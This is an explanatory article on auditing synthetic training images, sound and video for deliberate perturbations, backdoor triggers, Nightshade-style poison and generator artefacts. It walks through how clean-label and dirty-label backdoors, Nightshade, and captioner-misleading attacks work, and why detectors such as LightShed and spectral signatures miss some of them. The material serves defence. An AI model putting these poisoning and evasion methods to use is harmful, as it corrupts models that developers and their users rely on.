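# Auditing synthetic image, audio and video training data for hidden perturbations, backdoor triggers and style artefacts

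## What must be checked in generated images, sound and video

Synthetic data are training examples that a generative model has produced wholly or in part, including model-written captions and labels for real pictures. Developers train on them because they are cheap and because a weaker model can learn from a stronger one's output. *Echo-4o* (2025) gives the example of BLIP3-o, an open image model that followed instructions notably better after its developers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 image-text pairs from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Generated pictures can also supply plain backgrounds and combinations of attributes that photographs rarely show.

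Synthetic data can also carry signals that its users didn't ask for. A generator may leave style artefacts in every image, and someone with access to the data may have deliberately altered part of it. Auditing the data means looking for these signals, preferably before a model has learned from them.

### Why looking at a sample is not enough

An auditor can do a good deal to check text by reading it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), gives a reason in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning: text consists of discrete units, so an attacker who wants to go unnoticed must change whole characters or words while preserving the sentences' meaning. That is hard, though NIST adds that hidden attacks on text are becoming feasible. A pixel or a sound sample, by contrast, is a number on a fine scale, and a program can change it slightly without anyone seeing or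 hearing a difference.

In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could spot tampering in generated images. They told 20 people what tampering usually looks like, then showed them groups of five pictures, one of them altered, with 200 groups from each of three datasets. The participants picked the wrong picture 80.22% of the time, when guessing would give 80%. The alterations still worked on the models, with an average attack success rate of 71.74% over six datasets. This rate is how often a trained model does what the attacker wanted when given the relevant input. Cruder tampering is easier to spot. In *WaNet* (2021), 40 people who knew how the attacks worked sorted photographs of traffic signs into genuine and altered. With older methods they misjudged at most 7.7% of the images, but with a subtler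 method they misjudged 38.6% of the altered ones, when guessing would give 50%.

A signal can also be spread across a whole image. Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralCanary*, faintly blended one fixed image into every picture in a collection so that the owner could later test whether someone had trained a generator on it. The mark varies slowly across the frame, so zooming in on a corner reveals nothing. With thirty pictures from a suspect generator, the test was correct 94.8% of the time on average. This mark is benign, but a hostile one could have the same form.

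Sound and video add a time dimension to what must be checked. NIST cites an audio trigger that an attacker can insert unnoticed into live speech, and attacks on video classifiers that alter a few frames or all of them. Listening to an hour of recordings also takes about an hour. A signal may also be split between media. In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an attack with one part in the image and one in the accompanying text, each harmless alone.

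Some signals are only tendencies across many images, and a person looking at one picture has nothing to compare it with. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four image generators the same prompts and tested whether people and a neural network could tell the resulting images apart. After studying nine pictures from each of two generators, 69 people named the right source 62.61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The network averaged 99.99% on the same pairs of generators, but it needed many training images to be this accurate. When it had to choose among all four generators, where guessing gives 25%, it scored 60.96% with ten training images per generator and 100% with the full training set of thousands.

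A network can also identify the source of ordinary web images more accurately than people can. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of images drawn from three large collections. Volunteers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, generally scored 40% to 60%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

### Four kinds of hidden signal

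Deliberate perturbations are small changes to pixels or sound samples that people hardly notice but that alter what a model learns. The program Nightshade, for example, lets artists change their pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong meaning for a word such as "dog".

A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a pattern, a sound or a form of words. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor. In BadNets, which NIST calls the first backdoor poisoning attack and dates to 2017, the researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any image bearing the patch into the class they had chosen. Perturbations and triggers overlap, since a trigger can be too faint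 to see, as it was for the 20 people in the test by Xiang and colleagues. A poisoned example is any training example that someone has altered or inserted to change the behaviour of the resulting model.

Style artefacts are regularities, in colour for example, that a generator unintentionally leaves in its output. *CoDA* (2026) measured colour in more than 60,000 images per generator and found that photographs spread smoothly over a broad range of colours, while generated images have more irregular distributions and often a concentrated or muted palette. The difference persisted when each generated image copied the content and composition of a particular photograph, so subject matter does not explain it. A model trained on such images may pick up the palette. Xiang and colleagues argue that artefacts also make planted triggers harder to identify.

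Some traits, unusually, can pass from one model to another through training data that shows no visible sign of them. Under some conditions, a language model that favours owls can pass this preference to another model through lists of numbers that never mention owls, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. An auditor who inspects the lists one by one finds nothing wrong.

### Encoders, CLIP and diffusion models

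Many detectors work on features instead of raw pixels or sound samples. Features are the list of numbers that an encoder, a type of network, produces from an image, sound, video or text. Trained encoders tend to produce similar lists for inputs with similar content, so a program can measure how far apart two examples are or look for a small group far from the rest. A change that people cannot notice may stand out in the features or disappear from them, depending on what the encoder has learned to discard.

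CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text, and both map their inputs into the same feature space. A photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" are close together in that space, so the distance between a picture and its caption is a rough measure of how well they match.

Diffusion models produce many of the images that auditors will see. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes the noise it predicts, step by step. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

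### Wrong labels and right labels

A detector's effectiveness depends heavily on whether the attacker has changed the labels. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, defines the two cases for a training set of N pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y its label. The attacker alters M of the inputs, turning each x into x̂, and the poison rate is M/N. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also replaces y with a false label ŷ of their choice, giving (x̂, ŷ). In a clean-label attack, the label stays correct, giving (x̂, y).

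Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label any image with a certain faint pattern as a cat. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the pattern to pictures of dogs and labels them "cat". A person or a program can detect the mismatch by comparing the image with its label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the pattern to pictures of cats and labels them "cat". The labels are correct, but the model may come to rely on the pattern and later classify a dog as a cat when the pattern is present. The label for a generated image is often its prompt, so a clean-label example passes any check that the image shows what the prompt asked for.

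NIST says that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, and *HalluProbe* (2026) describes them as generally weaker. But they defeat the most natural defences. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), checking whether image and label agree suits dirty-label poison, while clean-label poison calls for audits of learned features or more robust training. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) is more pessimistic, judging most defences that act during training to be largely ineffective against poison that looks statistically normal. Published success rates probably overstate how well defences work, since Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority had been tested only against dirty-label attacks.

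Results on photographs also do not automatically carry over to synthetic data. When Xiang and colleagues tested COMBAT, an existing clean-label attack, it succeeded 22.70% of the time on average with original images and 7.86% with generated ones. Their own attack, designed for generated images, did far better on the same datasets. Its 20% poison rate is a share of one class, whereas the term normally refers to a share of the whole training set. With ten equal classes, 20% of one class is about 2% of the training set.

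### When a detector can act

A detector can act at four points, and they differ in what the auditor is able to do with a finding.

| Point | What the auditor examines | What a finding allows |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | The examples, with the help of models that already exist | Removing the example |
| After a trial training run | How a model trained on the suspect data responds to each example | Removing the example and training again |
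| On the finished model | The model's weights and responses | Repairing or discarding the model |
| At use | Each incoming input and the model's output | Blocking or correcting one answer |

Only the checks in the first two rows can clean a dataset, because only they assess individual training examples. An auditor of a finished model often cannot run them. *MM-BD* (2022) describes a defender who uses the classifier but has no access to its training set. This defender can fine-tune the model to unlearn the backdoor or prune the neurons involved. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the remedy of discarding the model. None of these remedies removes the poisoned images from the dataset, so they can still affect the next model trained on it. What NIST calls poison forensics is a partial exception. After an attack is discovered in a deployed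 model, investigators who have the training set can trace the attack to the examples responsible, though it may already have caused harm.

The literature usually sorts defences by stage. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025), for instance, has pre-training, in-training, post-training and inference stages, where in-training methods try to limit the effect of poison while the model learns. "Pre-training" here does not mean the first and longest phase of training a large model. The label can also mislead because it is sometimes applied to methods that train a model on the suspect data. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024) applies it to Confusion Training, which first trains a model on poisoned data to find the bad examples. Spectral signatures, a method that looks for poison in the features of a network trained on the suspect data, counts as pre-training in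 the survey by Li and colleagues but as in-training in the review by Abad and colleagues. In the stricter sense useful to someone who has just received a dataset, a pre-training audit happens before the intended model trains on the data and uses only models that already exist.

The difference is largely cost. A trial run requires training a model on the whole suspect set, discarding that model, removing the flagged examples and training again. This may take hours for a small classifier, but it could roughly double the cost of training a large image or video generator unless a smaller stand-in picks up the same hidden signal, which an auditor cannot assume. Abad and colleagues identify the need for additional models, often trained from scratch, as a common obstacle to using defences in practice.

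They also found that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed act after training and 33% during it, while pre-training and hybrid methods are rare, at less than 5%. The two pre-training methods in their own experiments, which did not use synthetic data, gave mixed results. On ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million images, Metasift was the only defence at any stage that held the attack success rate to about 1% and kept the classifier accurate. In one test of the other method, Incompatibility Clustering, the BadNets attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time, though it uses a simple visible patch.

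### Rare poison and false alarms

Suppose 100 images in a set of 1,000,000 are poisoned, a poison rate of 0.01%. A reviewer who opens 1,000 images at random has about a one in ten chance of seeing any poisoned image, and might well not recognise it. So the auditor runs a detector that catches 99% of the poisoned images (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones (its false positive rate).

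The detector catches 99 of the 100 poisoned images. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean images, which is 9,999. In general, with recall r, false positive rate f and poison rate p, the share of flags that are right is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

Here that is 99 / (99 + 9,999), or about 1%.

An auditor who only wants to clean the data can delete everything flagged, which removes 1% of the clean images and leaves one poisoned image behind. That may be acceptable, but the deleted images may include a disproportionate share of unusual, legitimate ones, since these are the most likely to look suspicious. The flags are very weak evidence of an attack. A set with no poison would produce about 10,000 of them, compared with 10,098 for the poisoned set, and a difference of 98 is about what chance variation would produce. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about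 1 in 10,000.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a filter for captioned images that uses fixed CLIP encoders and runs before the intended model is trained. Over 19 attacks, it averaged 98.44% recall and a 5.38% false positive rate. In a set of a million images with about 100 poisoned, it would flag some 53,800 clean images at those rates, and about one flag in 550 would be right. Even this estimate is generous, because recall may be lower when poison is scarce. Against one attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four of the tested rates below 5%. NIST likewise says that data cleaning in general works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data. TraceGuard also removed 5–10% of single-source collections that contained no poison.

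A poison rate of 0.01% is a plausible assumption. Apostol Vassilev of NIST puts the share that can induce failures at about 0.001%, or ten images in a million. For text models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If image, sound and video models behave in the same way, a detector with a fixed false positive rate does worse as collections grow, because ten times as much clean data produces ten times as many false alarms for the same number of poisoned examples.

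## Finding Nightshade images with LightShed

Researchers at the University of Chicago built Nightshade for artists who don't want image generators to train on their work. According to *Nightshade* (2023), the paper that introduced the program, fewer than 100 altered samples can corrupt how SDXL, a large version of Stable Diffusion, responds to a prompt, so a user who asks for a dog might get a cat. In a collection of a million images, 100 altered samples would be a poison rate of 0.01%, the same as in the earlier example.

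Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how the program works. The artist supplies a picture, say of a dog. Nightshade picks an unrelated concept, such as a cat, and has an image generator make a picture of it. It then adjusts the pixels of the dog picture so that its features move toward those of the cat picture. If x is the original picture, δ the perturbation, a the cat picture and F the encoder, the program looks for a δ that makes the distance

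‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖

small, while keeping δ below a limit on visible change. People still see a dog, and the caption "dog" is still correct. But a generator that learns from features like F's learns to connect the word "dog" with something close to a cat. To a person this is a clean-label attack, while in the encoder's features the label is wrong.

A hundred altered images can be enough to shift what a model learns about dogs, because the number of dog images in the collection matters more than its total size. Martin and colleagues note that even large training collections have relatively few images for many concepts, so a few dozen altered images can change what a model learns about one concept.

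Poisoning "dog" can also degrade the model's pictures of puppies and wolves, because the model represents related words in similar ways. This makes the poison harder to trace from its symptoms, since a developer who notices strange wolves and inspects the training images captioned "wolf" will find nothing wrong with them. *Nightshade* also reports that a moderate number of attacks on different prompts can destabilise a model so badly that it no longer produces meaningful images of anything.

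Glaze and Mist are similar to Nightshade but have different targets. Glaze, from the same laboratory as Nightshade, protects an artist's style. It compares that style with those of artists whose work is in the public domain, chooses one that is moderately different, and shifts the picture's features toward it. A model trained on the result should imitate the artist badly but still depict objects such as dogs correctly. Mist disrupts the noise removal in diffusion models. Its changes are easier to see than Glaze's, especially at high strength.

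### The artists' case and the model trainer's

In June 2025 the University of Cambridge said Glaze and Nightshade had been downloaded almost nine million times in total. Artists have few other means of protection. Copyright covers specific works, not styles, as legal analysts pointed out in 2025 when an OpenAI model began producing pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Artists can ask web scrapers to leave their pages alone, but scrapers can ignore the request, and *Nightshade* proposes the program as a last defence against those that do. Being a small part of a huge collection doesn't protect an artist either, because someone who fine-tunes a model needs only a handful of pictures to reproduce a style.

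The model trainer's case is easiest to accept when the trainer has done nothing wrong. A developer may buy a collection in good faith from a supplier who scraped part of it, or may receive generated pictures that someone later ran through a protection program. The harm from Nightshade also extends beyond the artist's own subjects and style, affecting everyone who asks the model for a picture of a dog.

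LightShed, the detector that most directly targets Nightshade, can find altered images and remove the perturbation. A trainer who finds an altered image and leaves it out of the training set does what the artist wanted. The two come into conflict when the trainer removes the perturbation and trains on the image anyway. LightShed's developers say they published it to show artists that existing protection tools are weak and to encourage better ones. According to its project page, they release the code only on request and only for research.

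### Filters that missed most of the poison

*Nightshade* tested the attack against three methods of detecting altered images and one of neutralising them. None of the four methods relied on knowing how Nightshade perturbs a picture.

One detector used training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts an example. A picture with cat-like features and the caption "dog" should have a high loss for a model already trained on images of dogs. The filter caught 47% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. Captioned images from the web are so diverse and noisy that many harmless ones also have a high loss. Deleting everything the filter flagged lowered Nightshade's success by less than 5%, because the 159 poisoned images that remained were more than enough for the attack to work.

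Another detector counted how often each concept appears in the captions, assuming that a poisoning campaign would make its target unusually common. (The paper calls this frequency analysis, but it doesn't involve image frequencies.) The method struggles even when the auditor knows how common each concept should be, because counts also vary by chance in clean data. The count for a concept expected in 10,000 captions will typically be off by about 100 in either direction, and Nightshade needs fewer than 100 examples.

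The remaining detector, which checked whether image and caption agree, also caught 47% of the poisoned images with a false positive rate of 10%. It probably missed the rest because Nightshade targets the features a generator trains on, while ordinary classifiers can still recognise the altered pictures. An agreement check that uses a different encoder may therefore match a poisoned picture of a dog to its caption, "dog".

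A smaller share of flags would be correct in a realistic collection, where poisoned images are rarer. The paper reports that 73% of the loss filter's flags and 63% of the agreement filter's flags were correct. By the formula given earlier, these figures imply that roughly 37% and 27% of the tested images were poisoned. If 100 images in a million were poisoned, the same recall and false positive rate would produce 47 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones.

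To neutralise the poison, the team replaced the original captions with new ones from a captioning model. This helps when an attacker has paired a picture with a false caption. It had little effect on Nightshade because a Nightshade picture of a dog already has a true caption, and a captioning model that recognises the dog writes "dog" again.

### How LightShed works

The filters tested for the expected effects of poisoning. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the perturbation itself, which is possible because anyone can run Nightshade.

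An auditor can run a clean picture x through the program to get an altered picture x′, then calculate the exact perturbation, δ = x′ − x. Repeating this with many pictures produces a set of examples with known perturbations, which the earlier filters lacked.

LightShed uses such examples to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then builds an output from that code. This autoencoder learns to output only the perturbation, whereas autoencoders usually learn to reproduce their input. Given a new image, it produces an estimate of the perturbation, written δ̂, which is itself a kind of image.

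LightShed then has to decide whether δ̂ contains anything. It calculates the Shannon entropy, which measures how varied the values in δ̂ are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with the i-th value. If δ̂ is blank, every pixel has the same value and H is 0. Martin and colleagues ran the trained detector with its original settings and report that it flags an image when H is above about 0.07. This is a low threshold, since H is already about 0.08 if one pixel in a hundred differs from an otherwise uniform background.

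A high value of H counts as evidence of tampering. This is easy to misread, because descriptions of LightShed also say that it exploits the low entropy of the perturbations. A perturbation's entropy is low compared with that of the image carrying it, which is why a network can learn to reconstruct it, but higher than that of a blank output.

After LightShed flags an image, it can subtract the estimated perturbation δ̂ to approximate the original. An auditor who only wants to exclude altered images can skip this step. The detector doesn't need captions or a trial run of the generator on the suspect data, so it works as a pre-training audit in the strict sense. It does require the program that made the perturbations.

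### How much the 99.98% figure establishes

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed correctly identified 99.98% of Nightshade images and 100% of clean images. The filters in the original Nightshade paper caught less than half of the poisoned images.

The recall of 99.98% implies a test with at least about 4,000 poisoned images, since one miss in 4,000 gives 99.975%. The false positive rate of zero is harder to interpret. If the test also included 4,000 clean images, finding no false alarms among them would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.075%. In a collection of a million images with 100 poisoned, that rate would produce about 750 false alarms, and only about one flag in eight or nine would be correct. The true rate may well be much lower. But to show that it is below 1 in 10,000, at which half the flags in this example would be correct, an auditor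 would need to test about 30,000 clean images without a false alarm.

The auditor's choice of clean images also matters. Generators leave their own frequency traces in images, and a network that has learned to detect faint regular patterns might flag those traces or miss a perturbation that they obscure. An auditor of synthetic data can address this with moderate effort by running Nightshade on output from the relevant generator, adding the results to the training examples, and measuring the false positive rate on untouched output from the same generator.

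### Why Nightshade's changes can be reconstructed

LightShed has to estimate a perturbation without seeing the clean picture, which is easier if perturbations follow a regular pattern. Martin and colleagues investigated whether Nightshade and Glaze perturbations do. They took nine pictures in different artistic styles and made four versions of each: clean, altered by Glaze, altered by Nightshade, and altered by Nightshade and then Glaze. They added 42 illustrations and 3D renderings for tests that didn't involve LightShed. They don't describe any of these pictures as the output of an image generator.

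The most informative evidence comes from Fourier analysis, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Each pattern also has a direction. In a rendering of a hand, the energy of the clean picture was concentrated along a few directions set by the shading, forming a star shape when plotted. The energy of Glaze's change was concentrated along the same directions. Nightshade's changes also followed the structure of the picture in the examples tested. Random noise would have spread its energy over all directions. The perturbation therefore depends in a regular way on the picture and the program, and a network can learn the relation from enough examples.

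Some of Martin and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. To find out where in a picture the perturbation sits, they blacked out one square of the clean version at a time and measured the average difference between the result and the altered version. This gives little support to their conclusion that the perturbations are tied to the picture's content, because the altered version is almost identical to the clean one. The measurement therefore mostly reflects how bright the covered square was, and nearly any faint perturbation would give a similar map. Their own results fit this, since on a smoothly shaded cube the maps for the different programs were almost indistinguishable and followed the lighting. Two of their frequency plots for the cube also disagree about the lowest frequencies, which both programs reduce in one plot and increase in the other.

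They also examined LightShed's encoder. Its second and especially its third layer responded most strongly to altered pictures, while many parts of the fourth and fifth layers hardly responded. When they plotted features from an intermediate layer, the four versions of each picture stayed close together, and the clean version separated from the Nightshade version only within each group of four. The features therefore depended more on what a picture showed than on whether a program had altered it. A general search for outliers in such features would tend to find unusual pictures rather than poisoned ones. LightShed avoids this problem because its output discards most of what the picture shows.

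Artists often want the protection of both programs, but applying one after the other left a stronger signal, adding more energy overall in the frequency plots than either program did alone. The combination also had the highest detection rate in a separate experiment. That experiment is the best available evidence on how LightShed handles unfamiliar and weak perturbations.

### Unfamiliar and weak perturbations

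For that experiment, Martin and colleagues added six kinds of noise to a single clean picture. Three kinds came from the protection programs, and three were random noise of different coarseness. They applied each kind with six masks, which controlled where the noise appeared, and at eight strengths. This gave 288 altered pictures, 48 for each kind of noise.

| Noise laid over the picture | Flagged by LightShed, out of 48 | Average entropy of the output |
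|---|---|---|
| Nightshade followed by Glaze | 48 | 2.460 |
| Nightshade | 45 | 1.271 |
| Fine random noise | 37 | 2.418 |
| Glaze | 24 | 0.908 |
| Coarser random noise | 20 | 0.164 |
| Coarsest random noise | 0 | 0.002 |

Martin and colleagues present 93.8% for Nightshade and 50% for Glaze as detection rates for pictures that artists might protect with these programs. But the numbers fit the artificial composites better, because 93.8% is 45 out of 48, and no whole number out of nine pictures gives that percentage. Weakening a program's noise with a mask also makes the noise harder to find. So the table doesn't contradict the 99.98% that Foerster and colleagues measured, and doesn't show that LightShed misses half of the pictures protected by Glaze.

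LightShed flagged fine random noise 37 times out of 48, although this noise carries no hidden concept and nobody designed it to mislead a generator. Photographs taken in poor light and pictures with artificial film grain contain similar noise, so an auditor should check how often LightShed flags them. LightShed never flagged the coarsest noise, and Martin and colleagues explain that this noise was unlike anything in its training. This result shows that LightShed can return a nearly blank output for an altered picture. It doesn't show that a successful attack escaped detection, because they didn't test whether the noise could harm a generator.

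Weak perturbations were harder to find. Across all six kinds of noise, LightShed flagged 30.6% of the pictures at the lowest strength and 72.2% at medium strength. The rate then fell to 66.7% at the highest strengths, a difference of two pictures out of 36. That is too few to support an explanation, though Martin and colleagues attribute the drop to heavy noise being hard to tell apart from artistic texture.

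Foerster and colleagues found that one LightShed model can recognise perturbations made by several techniques. This helps an auditor who expects the well-known programs. It offers much less assurance against an attacker who writes a new program and keeps it private, because the auditor can't use that program to make training examples. Public programs also change. Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offers version 2.2 and describes changes in version 2.1 to resist a new attack. A detector trained on one version needs testing, and perhaps retraining, when the next is released.

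### Detecting perturbations without samples of the attack

Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, tried to find "unlearnable" images without any samples of the attack. These images contain added faint patterns that are easy to learn and closely tied to the labels, so a classifier learns the patterns instead of the objects and performs badly on ordinary pictures. Some people add such patterns to protect their data, much as artists use Nightshade.

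The method works because a classifier learns the planted patterns faster than real objects, so early in training it does better on perturbed images than on clean ones. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier briefly on a random half of the suspect collection and tested it on the other half. They treated the images it got wrong as probably clean and moved them to a second set of labels, so a clean image of a dog might become "dog 2". Then they trained a new classifier on the relabelled collection and repeated the process. Over several rounds, the clean images moved to the second set of labels while the perturbed ones kept their original labels. One more round recovered perturbed images that the method had relabelled by mistake.

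They tested the method on standard collections of photographs. With 20% of the images perturbed, the average of its two error rates was 7.1% for one attack and 11.4% for another, where guessing would give 50%. The average was 40.0%, 46.2% and 49.0% for the other three attacks, so the method was of little use against them. With 40% perturbed, it worked reasonably well against four of the five attacks. These rates are thousands of times higher than the 0.01% at which Nightshade might operate, and the method also requires repeated training on the suspect data.

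Perturbations are also hard to detect from the way a model learns, because an auditor who doesn't know the attacker's goal doesn't know whether to look for examples that are suspiciously easy to learn or suspiciously hard. Yu and colleagues looked for easy ones, whereas the loss filter in the Nightshade paper flagged hard ones. Checking for both adds to the false alarms.

A trainer can also skip detection and process every image to try to destroy any perturbations. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that ordinary image-editing models can destroy the perturbations in protected images. This needs no samples from the attacker's program, but it also alters the clean images and leaves no record of which ones were tampered with. It also overrides the wishes of every artist whose work is in the collection.

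### Perturbed images with wrong captions

Unlike Nightshade, which leaves captions correct, a newer attack makes the trainer's own software write false ones. Developers of image generators now commonly use vision-language models, which take in pictures and produce text, to write detailed captions for their training images. Those captions are synthetic data even when the pictures are photographs. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) perturbed images so that they still looked normal to people but vision-language models consistently described them wrongly.

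The attacker doesn't have to change the text. They put the altered picture online, a scraper collects it, and the captioning model attaches a description of something else. These mismatched pairs are strong dirty-label poison, and a small number of them changed how the trained image generators behaved. Wu and colleagues also tried the attack on commercial captioning models from Google and Microsoft without access to their internals, and it succeeded more than 73% of the time.

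This undermines recaptioning as a safety measure. Recaptioning did little against Nightshade because the new caption meant the same as the old one. In this case, the new caption poisons the data, and the original caption, if there was one, may have been correct. A trainer who keeps the original captions can compare them with the new ones and investigate large disagreements, although web captions are often vague or wrong even when nobody has tampered with them.

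A perturbation that misleads the captioner also weakens automatic checks of whether a picture matches its caption. If the checking model's encoder is similar to the captioner's, the perturbation may mislead both in the same way, and the false caption will get a good score. A checker with a different encoder is more likely to detect the mismatch. So is a person, who can see that a picture captioned "cat" shows a dog, whereas a Nightshade picture appears to match its caption. But people can look at only a small sample of a collection with millions of images. Wu and colleagues found that defences can be effective until attackers adapt to them, and they expect this contest to lower the quality of training data and make image generators more expensive to develop.

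## Spectral signatures of backdoored images

LightShed learns from samples of the attack, which an auditor looking for a backdoor rarely has. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed a search that does not need them. The auditor trains a network on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor there, and then examines the network's features.

Suppose an attacker takes pictures of aeroplanes, turns one pixel grey in each and labels them "bird". Everything in these pictures except the pixel suggests an aeroplane, so the network can learn the false label only by giving the pixel a lot of weight. The network's features then contain a strong signal that the poisoned images share and real birds lack, so the poisoned images form a small group off to one side of the others labelled "bird". Tran and colleagues call the statistical trace of this group a spectral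 signature, after the spectrum of the features' covariance matrix. This spectrum describes how much the features vary in each of their main directions and is unrelated to the image frequencies of Fourier analysis.

### The direction of greatest variance

The method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect collection.
2. Take the features R(xᵢ) of every image xᵢ with a given label, usually from one of the network's last layers.
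3. Subtract the average of these features, R̄.
4. Find v, the direction in which the centred features vary most.
5. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along v, and remove the images with the highest scores.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every class, then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The score is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

The auditor has to set an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes 1.5 times that many from every class. In a collection with ten classes of 5,000 images, an auditor who allows for 500 poisoned images deletes 750 from each class, or 15% of the collection, even if none are poisoned.

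Suppose 100 images have the same label and two features each. The 95 clean images are centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 1 on each axis, and the 5 poisoned images are all at (6, 0). The poisoned images shift the overall average to (0.3, 0). On the first axis, the clean images contribute 0.95 to the variance and the gap between the groups contributes 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 1.71, for a total of 2.66. The variance on the second axis is 0.95, so the method chooses the first. Each poisoned image scores (6 − 0.3)², or about 32.5, while clean images score about 1.1 on average. Removing the seven or eight highest-scoring images removes all the poison.

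If the poisoned images are instead at (2, 0), the variances become 1.14 and 0.95. With only 100 images, an estimated variance of about 1 is typically off by 0.14 in either direction, so the second axis can easily appear to have the greater variance. If the method chooses that axis, the poisoned images score about 0 and it deletes only clean images. Even if it chooses the first axis, a poisoned image scores just 3.6, and five or six clean images will probably score higher if the clean features follow a normal distribution.

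Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the two groups separate. Let μ_D and μ_W be the average features of the clean and poisoned images, ε the poisoned share of the class (less than half), and σ² a limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The groups separate if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

"Separate" means that some cut-off along v has less than a fraction ε of the clean images above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images below it. The method succeeds in the first example even though the condition isn't met: the squared distance is 36, and the condition requires 6/0.05 = 120. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it has to guarantee success for every distribution with the given variance, including those with many extreme values.

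Rarer poison is harder to find because, under the formula, halving the poisoned share doubles the squared distance needed for the guarantee. If one image in 1,000 were poisoned, the groups would have to be about 77 standard deviations apart, compared with 11 in the example.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled photographs carrying a small mark, such as a single pixel or an X. They report in their introduction that 250 such images, 5% of one class's original size, can make a network misclassify more than 90% of marked test images. In their full results for the main network, 12 of the 18 attacks with 250 images exceeded 90%, and the weakest reached 74.2%.

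One round of cleaning removed every poisoned image in half of these 18 runs and left 57 in the worst run. The retrained networks misclassified between 0% and 8.3% of the marked images. In every run, the error rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained without poisoned images. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed between 92% and 93%.

The method left the most poisoned images behind where the attack had worked least well. The run with 74.2% attack success had 57 left, while runs above 95% had at most one. This fits the explanation, because a network that has barely learned the trigger does little to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. Training amplifies the signal, which was too weak to detect when Tran and colleagues tried the same calculation on raw pixels.

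In their published reviews, the NIPS 2018 reviewers of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* objected that the experiments used a single dataset and no attacker who knew about the defence. One reviewer also asked what would happen if a legitimate class contained distinct groups, such as bears, dogs and cats under the label "mammal". The published paper includes a test that merges cats and dogs into one class of "pets", and the method still removed nearly all the poison. But cats and dogs each made up half of that class, and a small, unusual group of legitimate images looks much more like poison. A few hundred generated pictures in a class of photographs could form such a group, and the 2018 experiments didn't cover that case.

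### Activation clustering

Another method from 2018, activation clustering, divides each class into two groups instead of scoring images along one direction. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) describes a version that first reduces the features to ten dimensions. The k-means algorithm then splits the images into two clusters so that each image is close to its cluster's centre. If the smaller cluster holds at most 35% of the class, the method flags every image in that cluster.

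The 35% limit exists because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. The limit doesn't prevent every false alarm. Tamang trained five networks on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting conditions. Activation clustering flagged nothing with three of the networks, but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 clean photographs with the other two. An auditor who ran the test once could therefore get a false positive rate of 3% or zero on the same data.

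With a small visible square as the trigger and a poison rate of 1%, activation clustering caught 91.6% of the poisoned photographs. At 5% it caught 96.0%. At 10% it caught none in any of five runs, although the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. At that rate, the attack added 5,000 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000, so half the resulting class was poisoned. Tamang suggests that the poisoned cluster exceeded the 35% size limit, but didn't check how k-means had divided the class.

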